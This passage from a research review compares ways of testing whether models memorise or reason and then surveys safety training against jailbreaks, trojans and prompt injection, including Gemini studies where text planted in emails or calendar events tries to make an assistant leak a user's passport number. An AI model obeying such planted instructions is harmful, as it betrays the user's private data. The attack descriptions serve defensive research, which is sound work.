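These objections suggest that, in training on variants, the source and variety of the solutions may matter as much as the choice between imitation and reward. Huan and colleagues varied both the training method and the source of the text, since one copy imitated another model's text and the other was rewarded for its own attempts. Training a copy to imitate its own correct solutions would separate the two effects. The same control would be useful for variants, because template solutions are both uniform and unlike the model's own writing. The studies of variants covered earlier provide only limited evidence on this question. Li and colleagues' model lost little clean accuracy when trained on its own repairs, and Liu and colleagues' programming models did little worse after training on altered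 instructions than on ordinary ones.

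## Tests that separate memorised patterns from reasoning

A model trained on word problems with irrelevant sentences might raise its score on new ones from 50 to 90 per cent for at least three reasons. It may have become better at working out which facts a problem needs, it may have learned to recognise the sentences its generator writes, or it may ignore anything that looks like an addition to a familiar problem. Suppose a problem asks how long a cook needs to cook some shrimp, and the correct answer is 140 minutes. If the added sentence says that fifty of the shrimp are slightly smaller, the model answers 140 in all three cases, so scoring only the answer can't distinguish them. If the added sentence instead gives the cook a second pan, the correct answer becomes 80, but a model that ignores additions still answers 140.

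### Edits that change the answer or the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains a simple and a hard variant of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. The original solution method still works on the simple variant, which usually just has different numbers, but it fails on the hard one. Both variants stay close to the original wording but have a new answer, so a model that recites the old answer is wrong. Twelve doctoral students made the edits, and a second person checked each answer.

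In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random to give presentations, and the question is how likely they are to be in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. A simple edit might change ten people to twelve. In the hard version, the three present in order, and the question is how likely the first presenter is to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

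| Accuracy, in per cent | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models in the study scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals. The small model that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained against misleading hints has since scored slightly higher on the hard versions than any of the 18.

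The drop in accuracy on the hard versions doesn't measure memorisation directly, because those versions need harder mathematics as well as a different method. To separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty, Huang and colleagues read wrong solutions to problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They estimated that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These estimates are rough because they come from only 20 errors. For all but three models, less than 10 per cent of errors came from giving the original problem's answer.

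The simple versions detect a cruder kind of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, which was fine-tuned on rewritten problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, is the closest model in the table to one trained on variants. It solved 32.3 per cent of the originals from MATH's training set, but only 7.3 per cent of their simple versions and 5.2 per cent of the originals from MATH's test set. Nearly all of its advantage on the training problems was specific to those problems, even though it was trained on rewritten copies. NuminaMath-7B, another model trained for mathematics, fell only from 51.2 per cent on the training-set originals to 44.5 per cent on their simple versions.

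Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. Nearly every model then did better on the simple version. On the hard version, the example helped models with some problems and misled them on others, and most models' net gain was less than 5 per cent. Any new prompt would have changed some answers for better and some for worse, given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem only half the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would similarly hurt a model on hard edits, but they didn't train any models to test this.

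*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such harm might depend on the training solutions. In a simplified setting with K solution methods, it proves that supervised fine-tuning generalises to a new mix of problems when each method they need makes up at least 1/log K of the training data. With 100 methods, that share is about 22 per cent, so at most four methods can reach it. Reinforcement learning generalises to every mix in this setting because it explores the methods and learns a balanced spread of them. The condition for supervised fine-tuning is sufficient but not necessary, so supervised fine-tuning may do better than the proof guarantees. Still, a model gets little practice at choosing between methods when each training template comes with one fixed solution.

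### Familiar puzzles with unfamiliar answers

When an edit makes a problem easier, difficulty is a less likely explanation for a model's failure. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered 25 well-known puzzles by hand to make 149 variants, many of them trivial, with different answers. In one familiar puzzle, a man has to measure out four litres of water with two jugs. In the variant, one jug already holds four litres, so he needs no pours, but a model answered that he needs one.

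In another familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. When the variant changed three years to three days, one model's answer was still the lions, on the grounds that they can't survive that long without food or water. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this confident repetition of a stock solution that no longer fits *phantom recall*.

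The six commercial and five open models were almost perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, was right 59.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 29.5 per cent. The open models scored between 22.1 and 49.7 per cent. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

Some failures may come from a reasonable guess about what the writer meant. In one variant, three ants at the corners of a triangle "all randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely they are to collide. Under the literal reading, they never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave 3/4, the answer when each ant picks either direction at random. One response included a note that the phrase had been interpreted as picking "a direction". Training on typing errors rewards this kind of correction,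 so it could make a model better at handling misspelt problems but worse at handling deliberate changes.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reduced the failures without any training by using a prompt that told the model to read the puzzle twice, avoid memorised solutions and assumptions, and check its answer against the question. The prompt raised the open models' accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 points, so some errors came from misreading the puzzle rather than from an inability to solve it. Tests run before and after training on variants should therefore use the same prompt. They should also include the original puzzles, since a model trained on many variants might answer the originals as if they had been altered.

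### Consistency under small edits

A model that has memorised a problem should fail when the problem changes slightly. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) states this as a hypothesis, that small changes make performance on memorised text collapse but lower it only gradually on text the model has understood. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, had already turned a similar idea into a score:

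memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model also solves after a small edit. Suppose a model solves 90 of its 100 training puzzles, but only 36 of those 90 after the edit. Its consistency ratio is 36/90, or 0.4. Its memorisation score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, which is the share of the 100 puzzles that it solves only in their original form.

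A low score is ambiguous, because a model scores 0 whether it solves every puzzle consistently or solves none. A moderate score is ambiguous too, because it can come from unreliable reasoning. If a model has an even chance of solving any puzzle, edited or not, its chance of solving the original and failing the edited version is 0.5 × 0.5, so it scores 0.25 without memorising anything. When the edits are as difficult as the originals, chance alone can't produce a higher average score, since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, where p is the probability of solving a puzzle. Scores well above this level need another explanation.

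Xie and colleagues used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In an example from *Logic-RL* (2025), a later study that used the same score, Zoey states that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver states that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Zoey must be a knave whether or not Oliver is lying. Her statement is therefore false, so Oliver is a knight. The edited puzzle changes Zoey's statement to "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight". She is still a knave, so this statement is also false, and Oliver is now a knave too. The reasoning is the same but the answer changes, which makes this a stricter test than an edit that keeps the answer.

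Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 logic puzzles with a given number of people. Both models memorised heavily, with memorisation scores of about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, twice what unreliable reasoning could explain. These scores were lower on puzzles not used in training, which also points to memorisation. Changing a puzzle's logic caused more failures than changing its names or the order of its statements.

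The models failed almost completely when the puzzle redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. Another possible cause is that every training puzzle used the same definitions, so the models could learn to solve the puzzles without using them. This explanation would match *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, which traced similar failures to fixed training prompts.

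### Memorising and generalising at the same time

The same fine-tuned models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. Before training, GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles, and random guessing would get all eight roles right once in 256 attempts on average. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with final answers but no reasoning, it solved 52 per cent of new ones, which memorised answers can't explain.

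Memorisation scores rose during training even as the models became more consistent. This can happen because the score multiplies a model's accuracy by the share of its solved puzzles that it fails after an edit. Suppose a model at first solves 30 per cent of its training puzzles and fails 80 per cent of those after an edit. Its memorisation score is 0.24, and it solves both versions of 6 per cent of the puzzles. If it later solves 95 per cent and fails half of those after an edit, its score doubles to about 0.48, but it solves both versions of nearly 48 per cent. A rising memorisation score therefore doesn't show that reasoning has got worse, and it is best reported with accuracy on the edited puzzles.

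Xie and colleagues also looked for reasoning inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones using Llama-3-8B's hidden states, and at some layers it was almost perfect. This is weaker evidence than the transfer to new puzzles, because they measured accuracy on the same 400 statements they had used to fit the classifier. Each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, enough for a classifier to fit almost any set of 400 labels. But the classifier did much worse on the model's hidden states before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had probably changed something relevant.

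Later work mostly supports the conclusion that memorising and reasoning can coexist. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on four-digit addition and on questions that require linking two facts, with some wrong labels. The models memorised the wrong answers but still computed the intermediate steps of the correct solution, and interfering with those steps also disrupted their memory of the wrong answers. *Memory Dial* (2026) increased the pressure to memorise during training and found no consistent change in accuracy on unseen questions. Its tests of robustness to altered inputs were inconclusive, so it doesn't show that memorisation is harmless for robustness.

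*Logic-RL* used the memorisation score to compare two training methods. One copy of a model was trained to imitate its own shortest correct solutions, and another was trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the memorisation score quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more, while the memorisation score barely rose and sometimes fell.

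Both copies learned from the model's own writing, which comes close to the control that Huan and colleagues' comparison lacked. The advantage of reinforcement learning in Huan and colleagues' study may therefore not come only from avoiding another model's text. But choosing the shortest correct solutions may have removed useful reasoning, and reinforcement learning also uses wrong attempts and keeps producing new ones.

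### Hiding part of the input

A *partial-input test* checks for shortcuts other than memorised answers. It removes information that a model should need, such as the question, to see whether the remaining text reveals the answer. The best-known case concerns SWAG, a dataset in which a model reads a video caption and chooses which of four endings comes next. One ending is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the others.

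*SWAG* (2018) tried to remove signs that its wrong endings were machine-generated. It trained a group of small classifiers to spot generated endings from features such as length and common words, then replaced the endings that were easy to spot. BERT, a newer and larger model, still reached 86.7 per cent after fine-tuning. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that BERT chose the right ending 74.8 per cent of the time when trained and tested without the captions. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it still scored 60.4 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing.

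On SWAG, BERT could get about four fifths of its advantage over guessing from the endings alone, so a high score was possible without connecting the caption to the ending. This doesn't prove that BERT ignored the captions when it had them, because it was trained separately for each version of the test.

Zellers and colleagues traced the problem to the generator. They repeated the filtering with BERT instead of the small classifiers, but BERT still picked the real ending about 75 per cent of the time, however many generated endings they replaced. When GPT, a stronger language model, wrote the endings, the filtering brought BERT's accuracy below 30 per cent. Filtering can only choose among the texts a generator produces, so it can't remove a marker that all of them share.

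Zellers and colleagues built a new dataset, HellaSwag, using GPT-generated endings that BERT often failed to reject. BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag. Measured from the 25 per cent expected from guessing, that is a retained gain of 0.16, close to the 0.14 in Jia and Liang's 2017 test with a modified generator. The two results are not quite comparable, because HellaSwag was built to be difficult for BERT and also added how-to articles. BERT trained on HellaSwag scored 46.7 per cent, while people scored above 95.

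Partial-input tests are harder to interpret when models are more capable. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions, most with four options.

The models' written reasoning showed that some relied on crude cues. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. A model that saw only the four options, not the question, correctly picked the engine because the others belonged in a kitchen. This cue stopped working when the engine was replaced with a gas stove, a right answer that also belongs in a kitchen.

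More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question probably was. On ARC, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one in 83 per cent of the cases it answered correctly and in 9 per cent of those it got wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that a high score without the question is not always a flaw. They can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. The written reasoning passed their consistency checks, but it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

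For models trained on variants, the change in score on a partial-input test is more useful than the score itself. A researcher could hide the question at the end of each word problem and ask the model which of the remaining sentences is irrelevant. The model should do better than chance even without the question, because some sentences are irrelevant to almost any question. But if training raises the score far more on the generator's sentences than on sentences people wrote, the model has probably learned to recognise some feature of the generator's writing.

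### Further training as a test

Two models with the same score can also differ in how well they keep their skills after later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open Alibaba model, on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and a second trained on 4,480 solutions once each. A third trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different correct solution almost every time.

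All three received the same amount of training and solved about 95 per cent of the test problems afterwards. Sheikh then trained them on unrelated material in one of three ways: one pass through a set of everyday instructions, a short stage on the same instructions at three times the learning rate, or a short stage at that higher rate on puzzles that rewarded answers without reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on the mathematics problems.

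| Solutions in training | Before further training | One pass of instructions | Harsh stage, instructions | Harsh stage, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579, repeated about eight times | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480, seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| New solutions to the same 579 problems | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Repeating the texts, rather than having few problems, caused the damage. The effect recurred in two more training runs, in two other models and with solutions from a stronger model, but the additional loss in the harsh instruction stage ranged from about 13 to 61 points across sets of repeated solutions. A copy of the nine-billion-parameter model that had seen each solution about three times was unharmed.

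A collapse of this kind doesn't show that the model had only memorised solutions. Five small updates on a total of 160 new reasoning examples restored almost all of the accuracy lost in the harsh instruction stage. Examples of reasoning about everyday requests, with hardly any mathematics, also worked. Sheikh concludes that later training suppresses the reasoning without erasing it. The test therefore measures how durable a skill is, and a researcher would need to add this recovery step to find out whether the skill is gone.

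Near-identical variants fall between the conditions that Sheikh tested. Each of Mondorf and colleagues' three difficulty sets had 2,898 variants from at most 99 templates, so even one pass through a set showed the model an average of about 29 solutions per template that differed only in details such as names and numbers. These could be as harmful as exact repeats if repeated wording is enough to cause the harm, but the changing numbers may prevent it if the model has to see exactly the same text. Mondorf and colleagues tested their models straight after training, when Sheikh's three copies were still indistinguishable, so their results can't show which is the case.

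The risk is plausible enough to justify having the model write several solutions to each variant and training it on a different correct one each time, which takes little extra effort. Mixing earlier material into later training also helped. When the original solutions made up 6.25 per cent of a milder later stage, the additional loss fell from 13.1 to 1.1 points. Further rounds of the variant loop might protect the model in a similar way, since they continue to train reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids exact repetition because the model writes new attempts at every step. On an arithmetic task, a model trained that way lost at most 4.2 points in the harsh stage with bare answers, while copies trained repeatedly on its solutions lost about 70 points.

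Sheikh's main results may not carry over to every model trained on its own failures. Qwen3.5-9B-Base could already solve most of the test problems, whereas the loop selects problems that a model gets wrong. On multiplication in base 7, which the model couldn't do within the length allowed, repetition mainly hindered learning. Straight after training, the copy trained on repeated solutions scored 37.9 per cent, and the copy trained on each solution once scored 66.3 per cent. All the experiments trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Training every weight might make the damage larger, smaller or harder to undo.

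### Results expected under each explanation

The table below compares the three explanations for a higher score on variants, assuming that the alterations in training never changed the answer. More than one explanation can be true at once, as the knights and knaves experiments showed for memorising and reasoning, so a model may produce a mixture of the results in the table.

| Test | Learned the generator | Gained general skill | Learned to ignore irrelevant changes |
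|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Large gain | Gain | Large gain |
| Held-out generator | Little gain, or a loss if the new text keeps the style but not the marker | Similar gain | Similar gain |
| Held-out perturbation | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain if the new alteration is also irrelevant, otherwise none |
| Held-out task | No gain | Some gain, smaller on less related tasks | Gain only if the task contains distractions |
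| Clean accuracy | Unchanged, or lower if the shortcut spreads to ordinary problems | Higher, unless already near its maximum | About the same |
| Answer-changing edits | No gain, or a loss if the edits resemble the generator's text | Gain | No change if the model can tell which edits matter; a loss, often with the original answer, if it ignores them all |

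## Evidence from safety training and deployed assistants

Developers also train models on their own failures to stop them from helping with harmful requests, or from obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page (*prompt injection*). The loop is the same as for mathematics problems, but success is harder to measure. A model that refuses every request withstands every attack, so researchers also have to check how often it refuses harmless ones. Unlike typing errors, attacks also change in response to the defence, because a person whose attack fails can try another.

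A defence can therefore look strong or weak depending on whether it is tested on attacks like those in training, stored attacks from another source, or new attacks developed against the trained model. For example, the retrained film-review classifiers described earlier still failed against attacks from a new search.

### Attacking hidden states instead of inputs

One way to prepare for attacks that nobody has thought of is to train without writing any attacks at all. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, altered the model's hidden states during training and left its inputs alone. They reasoned that a failure may be hard to trigger with any input a tester can find, but easier to trigger from inside the network. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g the part after it, the objective is

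minimise over θ: Σi [ max over δ of L(g(f(xi) + δ), yi) ]

with a limit on the size of δ. This is the min-max objective with the perturbation moved from the input to the hidden state. Some of the altered states could never arise from a real input. Training on them may cover failures that no tester has found, or it may spend effort on failures that can't happen.

To test this, Casper and colleagues planted *trojans*, hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer, in their models. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random noise in the hidden states. They tested an image classifier against the trojans and 18 types of attack absent from training. Latent training gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean data and robustness. By their summary measure, it improved robustness to the unseen attacks 68 per cent more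 than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to those attacks than before.

The advantage almost disappeared for text. On an injury-description classifier tested with human-written adversarial examples, latent training improved the same measure by only 1.1 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to alter by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, so the supposedly unforeseen attacks may have influenced the method. In some set-ups, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

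### Widening the range of training prompts

Language models trained against optimised attacks can still comply with a harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) attributes this to a small, fixed set of training prompts. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small changes to each prompt, but a request in another tense or language may not be close to any of the training prompts.

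Their method, *Distributional Adversarial Training*, uses a diffusion language model to write more prompts. An ordinary language model writes a response to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so the researchers can fix a harmful response and have the model fill in a prompt that might have led to it. The method has four steps:

1. Take a harmful response for each of 100 types of harmful request.
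2. Have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each response.
3. Try the prompts on the model that needs training, have another model judge how harmful its answers are, and keep the 16 most effective prompts of each type.
4. Train on these 1,600 prompts with *continuous adversarial training*.

The last step, which comes from earlier work, shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. It uses the quantity

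log P(harmful response | prompt + δ) − log P(refusal | prompt + δ)

The search chooses the shift δ that raises this quantity, and training adjusts the model to lower it. A KL divergence penalty keeps the model's answers in ordinary conversations close to what they were.

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from another collection, so each percentage point of attack success below is one request. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of requests answered in XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. MixAT combines embedding attacks with optimised text, and circuit breakers redirect hidden states associated with harmful answers.

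| Training | Optimised strings | Rewrites by a language model | Random alterations | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent (a later version) | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
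| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without embedding shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Distributional training reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 36 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the next best method. But almost all of this advantage comes from the prompts written by a diffusion model, which also generated the method's training data. The other four attacks had an average success rate of 4.5 per cent after distributional training, 4.3 per cent after continuous training and 2.5 per cent after MixAT. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the rates were 2, 8.5 and 1.8 per cent, respectively.

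The table shows that the older methods failed against a generator they had not trained on. Continuous training, for example, lowered the success rate of diffusion-written prompts only from 98 to 88 per cent. It is less clear whether training on those prompts protects against rewordings from yet another source. The main results include no separate test of translated or past-tense requests, the examples that motivated the method.

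The model trained on diffusion prompts without embedding shifts gives some idea of how much those prompts help by themselves. The success rate of diffusion-written prompts fell by 75 points and that of random alterations by 11, a retained gain of 0.15, which is about the same as in Jia and Liang's test with a modified generator. The success rate of plain requests fell by more than that of random alterations, from 33 to 4 per cent.

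Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on diffusion-written prompts differs from the loss on natural prompts by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures the average difference between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can measure ε for all natural prompts. The proof also assumes prompts drawn directly from the diffusion model, but the training set keeps only the most effective 1.6 per cent. Finally, a low average loss offers limited protection against an attacker who searches for prompts with a high loss.

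All the adversarial training methods made Llama refuse more harmless requests. Distributional and continuous training both lowered its XSTest score from 66.0 to 46.4 per cent. Qwen's score fell from 74.8 to 54.4 per cent after continuous training and to 46.4 after distributional training, so some of the added protection from distributional training could come from refusing more often. Llama's scores on general knowledge and science hardly changed, but Qwen lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 3.5 to 4.6 on two sets of science questions. When Hu and colleagues varied the settings to compare methods at similar levels of compliance, distributional training still gave the most robustness, although they tested this only against diffusion-written prompts.

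Training on 16 prompts per type of request instead of one lowered the success rate of diffusion-written prompts from 54 per cent to 22 per cent. A model trained on the 16 most effective of each 1,000 prompts resisted 78 per cent of these attacks, compared with 39 per cent for one trained on the 16 least effective. This difference favours training on failures, but the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, so the test can't reveal drops in performance on data from other sources, like those that Kaushik and colleagues found.

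### Planted instructions in emails and calendars

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks developed against the trained model. It studied an assistant that can read and send a user's emails and update calendar events. When the user asks for a summary, text planted in the email or event is meant to make the assistant pass on private information, such as a passport number. In every setting, at least one automated attack succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70 per cent of cases, and developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

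To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues used three search methods to write attacks, then had a language model generate thousands more from these. For each successful attack, they got a safe response for the model to imitate by adding a warning to its prompt and keeping only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. As in consistency training, the examples stayed close to what the model would normally write, which they hoped would limit any loss of quality. They also used reinforcement learning.

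The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. For the test, each search method generated new attacks against the model being evaluated. The table shows the percentage success rate of each method's best attack.

| Search method | Email (in training): Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar (held out): Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
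| Actor-critic (natural language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search (unnatural strings) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the three attack methods, success fell by 47 points on both email and the calendar, a retained gain of about 1, so the average protection carried over fully to the new tool. But the strongest attack's success rate fell by 46 points on email and only 5 on the calendar, a retained gain of 0.12. An attacker who tried all three methods on the calendar would still have succeeded nearly every time.

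An attack can also fail because the search was the wrong one, as with Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers. That may be why beam search found nothing that worked against the calendar tool (the zero in the last row), since TAP succeeded against the same model in 94.6 per cent of cases.

These figures cover attacks adapted to the model, but all three search methods had also supplied attacks for training. The evaluation therefore tests generalization to a new tool but not to a new kind of attack generator. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so adversarial training may not account for the whole change. Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss on other tasks.

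Defences added around the model had similar weaknesses. Shi and colleagues tested eight on Gemini 2.0, including warnings in the prompt and separate classifiers, against all three search methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method, attacks developed with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks developed without it. The researchers recommend several layers of defence, since training covers known attacks and nobody can list all the possible ones.

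### Repeated attack and retraining

Developers can respond to attackers who adapt by continuously finding new attacks and training against them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker for the Atlas browser, in which an agent reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, so it learns from both its successful and failed attacks. According to passages that ITPro quoted, OpenAI continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed.

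Each round prepares the agent for attacks the attacker can find, which may differ from those outsiders will try. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Ranking conflicting instructions

OpenAI has also tried to teach a general rule in place of a list of attacks. Under an *instruction hierarchy*, the system message set by the model's provider outranks the developer of an application, who outranks the user, who outranks text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule by starting with every possible response and working down the ranks. If C(i) is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

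allowed(i) = allowed(i − 1) ∩ C(i), if any response remains; otherwise allowed(i − 1)

If the system message bans the word "pixel" and a user asks what a pixel is, the model can satisfy both by explaining it in other words. If the user insists on the word, the model should ignore that part of the request.

The training tasks are deliberately simple, so that failures come from mishandling conflicting instructions and not from the difficulty of the task. Each task has a high-priority instruction, a short program that checks whether the response obeys it, and a blank for a lower-priority message. A second language model fills the blank by trying a message on the model in training, checking whether the attack worked, and revising the message within a fixed number of attempts. This attacker is not trained, but its messages still get harder to resist because it tests them on an improving model.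 In this respect, it falls between the fixed hints and the adaptive adversary that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared.

Some tasks include harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure, so the model can't do well by refusing whenever it sees the word "password".

After the researchers trained GPT-5-Mini in this way, it became more resistant to three kinds of attack held out from training: fake system messages, attacks from another trained model, and stored attacks written by people. The table shows how often it obeyed the higher-ranked instruction on tests further from the training data, and when people devised new attacks against each model.

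| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user, conversations from earlier human attacks | 84% | 95% |
| System message against developer, same source | 86% | 86% |
| Developer against user, same source | 83% | 95% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten conflicts | 82% | 89% |
| OpenAI's stored prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |
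| New attacks by people, on the training tasks | 64% | 88% |

The perfect score on stored prompt injections shows that training on artificial conflicts can extend to an assistant that uses tools. It is weak evidence of robustness to determined attackers, who succeeded on much simpler tasks. In the test reported in the last row, 127 paid workers revised their attacks as they went and earned bonuses for successes. Their success rate fell from 36.2 to 11.7 per cent, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks responses for violations, lowered the rate to 7.1 per cent.

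A group of attackers is much more likely to succeed than one person. Most combinations of model and task type had 17 workers assigned. If each independently had an 11.7 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 88 per cent of the time. Successes probably clustered in the weaker task types, which would lower that figure.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against a fixed version of the defended model, starting from a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. The attacker's success rate started low and rose as training continued, but stayed lower with the monitor in place than without it. Overall, the robustness gains extended well to stored attacks from new sources but weakened when the attacker could train against the finished model.

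Scores on science questions and competition mathematics stayed about the same, but people's preference for the model's answers fell from 46 to 40 per cent, and its win rate in conversations against the older o1 model fell from 71 to 66 per cent. Removing the tasks that penalise needless refusal raised average robustness from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent but lowered helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent, so the test has to measure usefulness as well as robustness. These comparisons vary the tasks but not the attacker, so they don't establish how much the adapting messages contributed.

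*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) makes training data from two conflicting text-processing instructions. Running a program for each instruction produces a preferred response and a rejected one, so a language model doesn't have to write either.

### How the automated-researchers study made its held-out tests

The studies so far each test one training method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent and compare many, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy and deception. They could see a method's scores on three to five benchmarks per fault, but not the test questions. Each score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had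 achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

A further benchmark for each fault stayed hidden from the agents, in files that only a separate evaluation program could read. Chen and colleagues wanted it to test the same underlying fault in different material, and they varied the material in three ways:

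- *New scenarios.* For power seeking, the hidden test used other games from the same collection of text adventures.
- *A new domain.* For jailbreaks, it used a family of attacks absent from the visible benchmarks, with a different method of grading. For unsupported claims, it moved to checking summaries.
- *A new format.* For prompt injection, it moved to an agent that uses tools.

The first of these is close to held-out items, and the other two are further away, but none of them tests a different fault. For example, a method that stops a model from lying under pressure might do nothing about a model that lies when told to.

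The method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another benchmark to test the chosen methods independently. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

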